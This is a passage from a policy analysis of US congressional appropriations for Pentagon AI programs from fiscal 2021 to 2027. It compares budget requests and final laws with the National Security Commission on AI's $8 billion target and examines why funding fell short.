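The final law provided $36 billion more than the request. The Defense Subcommittee's June bill included almost none of that increase, while Tester's bill already included about $30 billion of it. House negotiators agreed to the larger total, but the House bill is not evidence that the subcommittee had sought it.

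Procurement received the largest part of the increase, $17.3 billion. Research received $9.7 billion, more than the Commission's entire AI target for 2025. Inflation explains little of the research increase, because only about $1 billion of the $8 billion that the law included to cover higher prices was for acquisition programs. The rest went mainly to fuel, pay-related allowances and other running costs. By December, Congress had enough new research money to make a large start on the Commission's plan.

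A proportional share of the money Congress added for research would have left AI programs far behind the Commission's schedule. The final law raised research funding 7.5 percent above the request. The same percentage increase on the Commission's $1.5 billion starting point would have been about $110 million. Reaching the lower benchmark from that starting point would have required another $2 billion, about a fifth of everything Congress added for research.

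The totals do not show whether AI received even an ordinary share. Answering that requires checking individual lines in the explanatory statement, which contains hundreds of changes to the request. According to Towell and Keys, Congress may use dozens of phrases to mark increases and cuts, so a search for "artificial intelligence" could miss relevant programs. Their overview of major acquisition issues covers nuclear forces, precision weapons, missile defense, space, ground vehicles, ships, aircraft and faster purchasing, but has no section on AI. They would probably have included one if Congress had added $2 billion for AI, though they could easily have left out smaller increases.

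AI was more prominent in that month's defense policy law. *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2023*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, describes many AI provisions for the Pentagon and civilian agencies. The Senate passed the act on December 15, a week before it approved the spending package.

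## After 2023: how large the gap was, and why

By its own count, the Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI for fiscal year 2025, the same as for 2024 and far short of the Commission's $8 billion target for 2025. One outside count is far above $8 billion, but it includes whole programs in which AI plays only a part.

### The gap through 2025

The table extends the illustrative path of 52 percent annual growth to 2025 and compares it with the amounts the Pentagon labeled as AI in its requests. The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Those for 2024 and 2025 come from DefenseScoop's *Why the Pentagon didn’t request higher funding for AI in fiscal 2025* (2024).

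| Fiscal year | Path to $8 billion | Pentagon's AI request | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $1.5 billion | $0.84 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 2022 | $2.3 billion | $0.87 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 2023 | $3.5 billion | about $1.1 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 2024 | $5.3 billion | $1.8 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 2025 | $8.0 billion | $1.8 billion | $6.2 billion |

The 2023 figure of $1.1 billion is the weakest. It comes from a blog post, Defense Tech Insights' *DoD AI Investments Double* (2025), which credits Stanford and government analyses. *Pentagon's $1.8 billion AI request keeps US in 'race to achieve superiority'* (Elkind, 2023) reports that the 2023 request did not put a dollar amount on AI.

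The two sets of figures also have different starting points, because the amount the Pentagon labeled as AI in 2021 was only 56 percent of the Commission's baseline. A fairer test applies the Commission's growth rate to the Pentagon's own 2021 figure. At that rate, AI requests would have reached about $4.5 billion in 2025, but the actual request was 40 percent of that. Requests slightly more than doubled in four years, growing about 21 percent a year on average, and all of the growth came by 2024.

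Even this assumes the label kept the same meaning. The $1.8 billion for 2025 was to support workforce development and department-wide data management as well as AI tools. When DefenseScoop asked which programs it covered, officials could not immediately list them all.

These amounts are requests, and Congress can provide more. For fiscal year 2024, Senate appropriators proposed $281 million above the request for AI, according to Shephard Media's *US to increase funds for artificial intelligence capabilities in FY2024*. If the final law had included all of it, the total would have been about $2.1 billion, less than half the benchmark. For 2025, Congress would have had to more than quadruple the request to reach the benchmark. It funded the Pentagon that year through a full-year continuing resolution instead of a regular defense bill.

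The much larger outside count, $20.9 billion in the 2025 request for programs related to AI and machine learning, comes from *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* by GovWin, a market research service for government contractors. GovWin counts a program's full funding even when the program combines AI with other technologies. By the same method, the 2023 total was $2.4 billion higher, so the count fell during a period when the Commission wanted funding to rise steeply. A count this broad would probably also have put the 2021 baseline far above $1.5 billion.

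The Pentagon therefore almost certainly did not reach the $8 billion goal. It would exceed that figure only under a count much broader than the Commission's.

### Why the totals disagree

Appropriators had asked for a better count before the Commission published its report. In December 2020, the House-Senate agreement on fiscal year 2021 spending ordered the director of the JAIC to give Congress an inventory of all the Pentagon's AI activities within 120 days. The inventory was to list each program's budget line and its current and planned funding. The negotiators were worried about poor coordination among the department's many AI programs.

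The JAIC delivered the inventory in April 2021, while the Defense Subcommittee was reviewing the 2022 budget. It listed 685 projects and budget lines that included AI work but gave no dollar total. JAIC officials said they could not produce one because AI had no line of its own in the budget documents. They had also left out classified activities and anything in the operations and maintenance accounts, and could not estimate how many activities were missing.

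The Pentagon's $874 million figure for 2022 was also incomplete. A JAIC official told GAO that it included the center's operating budget and some, but not all, other AI investments. The inventory from the same year excluded that operating budget, so the two official counts covered different sets of activities.

AI spending is hard to measure, partly because AI is usually a feature of a larger system and its cost can't easily be separated from the rest. An analyst could miss the cost of software that helps a missile recognize a target, or could count the whole missile. The Pentagon's rules for reporting technology budgets also exempt many investments that are part of weapon systems. When GAO surveyed 39 defense organizations, it found no consistent definition of AI and no common way of tracking it.

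The JAIC tried to classify AI spending using three categories that the Commission had recommended: "core AI," "AI enabled" and "AI enabling." The Pentagon treats the exact definitions as sensitive, but judging by their names, the categories seem to separate AI itself, systems that use it, and the data and computing that support it. Eric Schmidt had described the $8 billion as money for "core AI," so the Commission probably meant the narrowest category, which is another reason not to compare its target with GovWin's total.

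In September 2023 the Pentagon issued common terms for data and AI, and after a White House request it drew up a roadmap for collecting AI budget data. GAO accepted both as fulfilling its recommendations. But the roadmap did not provide a public total, and officials still had trouble explaining the $1.8 billion in March 2024.

Congress's usual budget comparisons do not isolate AI spending, which is spread across several broad categories. For fiscal year 2025, for example, the Congressional Research Service compared the request, the House and Senate bills and the final law by categories such as military personnel.

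### The reports Congress required

The 2022 defense policy law gave Congress another way to track the recommendations. Section 247, which ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247* reproduces in full, required the Secretary of Defense to decide whether to carry out each Commission recommendation about the Pentagon and to report on them every year for two years. For each recommendation the Secretary decided to carry out, the report had to include a plan, a schedule and any additional resources the department needed. If the Secretary considered a recommendation unwise or impractical, the report had to explain why.

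These reports were for the congressional defense committees, including the Defense Subcommittee. The Secretary also had to brief the committees at least once a year on programs that advanced the recommendations and on "the amount of funding provided" for each.

An earlier version by Chrissy Houlahan, the Pennsylvania Democrat who had asked about the cost of the Digital Service Academy in March 2021, would have made the money easier for outsiders to follow. Her amendment, published by the House Rules Committee, would have required the President's budgets for 2023 and 2024 to list the funding and programs that advanced the Commission's recommendations. The final law dropped that requirement and put the funding figures in the briefings instead. It also did not require the Pentagon to publish the reports.

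The law's reporting requirements came too late to be of much use for the first two budgets. The law took effect in December 2021, so the Pentagon could deliver its first annual report as late as December 2022, six months after the House committee had approved its 2023 bill. If the department met its deadlines, the subcommittee had much better information for 2024, and the lack of detail in the Commission's funding table was a weaker explanation for inaction from then on.

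### Low requests and spending caps

The Pentagon's low requests explain more of the gap than any other factor. To reach the 2024 benchmark, appropriators would have had to add $3.5 billion to its AI request, almost twice the amount requested.

The Pentagon attributed its flat request for 2025 to the Fiscal Responsibility Act, a June 2023 deal that suspended the federal borrowing limit in exchange for caps on discretionary spending. Exceeding the caps would have triggered automatic cuts. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said the department had put near-term readiness and its people first, and a spokesperson said it had reduced programs that would not deliver until the 2030s. The request for all research and development fell from $145 billion to $143.2 billion, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon trims tech research funding request; AI, networking flat*.

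The caps are a reasonable explanation for 2025, but not for the earlier requests, because the administration had sent Congress its budgets for 2022, 2023 and 2024 before the caps existed. Even in 2025, the Commission's target of $8 billion would have been less than 6 percent of the research request. The caps made that target harder to meet, but the Pentagon could still choose what to cut.

In CRA's *Department of Defense FY 2025 Request* (2024), the Computing Research Association blamed that choice. The 2025 request was lower than the previous year's for every early stage of research:

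- basic research, down 1.1 percent
- applied research, down 3.7 percent
- advanced technology development, down 4 percent

DARPA's request also fell, by 0.4 percent. The association concluded that research did not appear to be a priority for the Pentagon's leaders. It also accused them of "budget gamesmanship", saying they take money from research because they know Congress values research, and spend the money on something else.

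If that is right, a low request is partly a bargaining tactic, and appropriators should expect to correct it. They often did so for research as a whole. The final law for 2023 provided $9.7 billion more than the request, but there is no sign that AI received anything close to the $2.4 billion it would have needed that year. The weak requests made an increase harder but not impossible.

### Late budgets

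Congress did not finish a defense spending bill on time in any year from 2022 to 2025. In early March 2024, five months into the fiscal year, the Pentagon had no full-year budget and could not use the money it had requested for AI. According to Roll Call's *Pentagon’s priority on AI spending could shield it from cuts* (2024), CDAO head Craig Martell said the office had to "cannibalize some things" to keep others going.

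Stopgap funding especially hurts a field that is supposed to grow quickly and depends on new programs. A company may not be able to wait six months for its first military contract.

But delays cannot explain most of the gap. If Congress had approved the Pentagon's full AI request on the first day of every fiscal year, the 2025 total would still have been $1.8 billion.

### Doubts that the Pentagon could use the money well

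The Commission had expected some skepticism. In their March 2021 testimony, Schmidt and colleagues warned that if AI systems often failed or behaved unpredictably, "Congress will not fund them." They also called the shortage of digital talent the greatest obstacle to making the Pentagon AI-ready by 2025.

GAO later found weaknesses in how the department managed AI. None of the nine AI strategies and plans that GAO examined in 2022 fully described the resources and investments they required. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that GAO had also found no department-wide guidance for buying AI, although the Pentagon planned to spend billions of dollars on the technology. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs required AI skills.

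A sudden fivefold increase would have heavily strained such an organization. The Commission recognized this risk for the Electronics Resurgence Initiative, DARPA's microchip program, and recommended that its funding rise each year "as absorptive capacity increases", meaning as the program became able to use more. The Commission attached no similar condition to the $8 billion.

Some evidence suggests that these doubts affected appropriators. The 2022 law withheld a new $200 million AI fund until the Pentagon had presented a spending plan. House appropriators also demanded test results before the Army could buy more of its digital headsets. But they did not mention poor management of AI in the AI passages of their reports for 2022 and 2023. Most of GAO's findings also came too late to influence either bill. The main exception is the incomplete inventory of April 2021.

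The doubts should also have eased with time, because the Pentagon has carried out six of the seven recommendations GAO made in 2022. The one still open concerns who is responsible for what when defense organizations work together on AI.

### Other priorities and objections to the Commission's case

The Commission's target for AI alone was more than half of the Pentagon's entire 2022 request for science and technology, which was $14.7 billion. Some of the AI money could have gone to later-stage development, but an increase of this size would still have required large cuts elsewhere or a much larger research budget.

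Competition for money is an explanation that fits the House record well. In 2021 the committee cut Navy programs to restore a destroyer, and in 2022 it saved five ships that the Navy wanted to retire. Ships have shipyards, crews and members of Congress to defend them, while the Commission's AI target did not have a list of programs.

Private investment may also have made the request seem less urgent. CSIS noted that American companies invested more than $109 billion in AI in 2024, and welcomed this because industry can work at a scale that government research cannot. But it concluded that public funding for civilian AI research had fallen "far short" of the Commission's goal. Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project had also complained that the CHIPS and Science Act was underfunded. Both criticisms were mainly about civilian programs, which the Defense Subcommittee does not control.

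Opponents of higher military AI spending had a more basic objection, that the Commission was encouraging an arms race. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* made this criticism in 2021, but it also noted that senior officials were giving the report "close and admiring attention" and that leaders of both parties shared the Commission's view of competition with China. Appropriators therefore probably did not hold back because they rejected the Commission's argument.

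The commissioners' business interests may also have made the House committee cautious. Some commissioners came from technology companies that could have profited from a larger AI budget, and the Commission published no breakdown that would have let outsiders check its $8 billion figure. These are good reasons to examine the figure closely. But the committee did not raise these concerns in its explanations of its 2022 and 2023 bills, so there is no evidence that they affected the funding.

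### The 2026 request and House bill

The Pentagon's latest request, made in April 2026, was for $1.5 trillion in fiscal year 2027, including $1.15 trillion through the yearly spending bills (DefenseScoop, 2026). Several technology items in the request are larger than the Commission's entire AI target, but they fund different things.

| Part of the 2027 request | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
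| AI and joint command and control | $58.5 billion | Includes $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal", as well as systems that help commanders share information and choose targets |
| Autonomy, drones and logistics in contested areas | $53.6 billion | Buying, operating and maintaining unmanned systems, and training people to use them |
| Science and technology | $25.7 billion | Early-stage research in many fields, including batteries and nuclear energy |

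The AI and science figures come from MeriTalk. The $58.5 billion is more than seven times the Commission's target, but it combines AI with command systems and does not show how much would pay for research.

The drone money is even less suitable for the comparison. Most of it is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, whose budget would rise from $225.9 million in 2026 to about $54 billion. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the total covers "all unmanned efforts", including purchases and upkeep. Some drones use AI, but buying them is not AI research. CSET had also found that much of the military's research on autonomy did not involve AI.

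The Commission's other research goal, a 3.4 percent share for science and technology, looks no closer. Science and technology makes up about 2.2 percent of the request for the yearly bills, or 1.7 percent of the full $1.5 trillion. The comparable share in the 2022 request was about 2 percent.

Much of the new technology money would also bypass the Defense Subcommittee. The Pentagon requested $350 billion outside the regular spending bills, through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget laws by a simple majority. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reported that most of the drone money depends on reconciliation. The Pentagon's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* lists $102.5 billion of the reconciliation request under next-generation technology and autonomy. That is close to the combined cost of the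 drone plan and the AI arsenal, so most of the arsenal may depend on reconciliation too.

Congress may never provide that money. Defense Daily reported that two senior Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee opposed another reconciliation bill, and one of them, Mitch McConnell, thought it was safe to conclude there would not be one.

House appropriators released their own bill in June 2026. According to Breaking Defense's *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27* (2026), its total was in line with the Pentagon's request for regular funding, after accounting for items funded in other bills, such as military construction. The full committee approved it 34 to 27 on June 24, as the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026) announced.

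Ken Calvert, who now chairs the subcommittee, warned in 2022 against taking money from urgent needs to pay for future capabilities. In 2026 he emphasized the need for munitions, weapons and technology. MeriTalk described the bill as funding major Pentagon technology priorities, but the bill's total does not show how much money AI research would receive.

The bill would also let Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut $1 billion from across the department on the assumption that AI tools will reduce costs, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Defense Bill Summary*. The Democrats called that assumption false.
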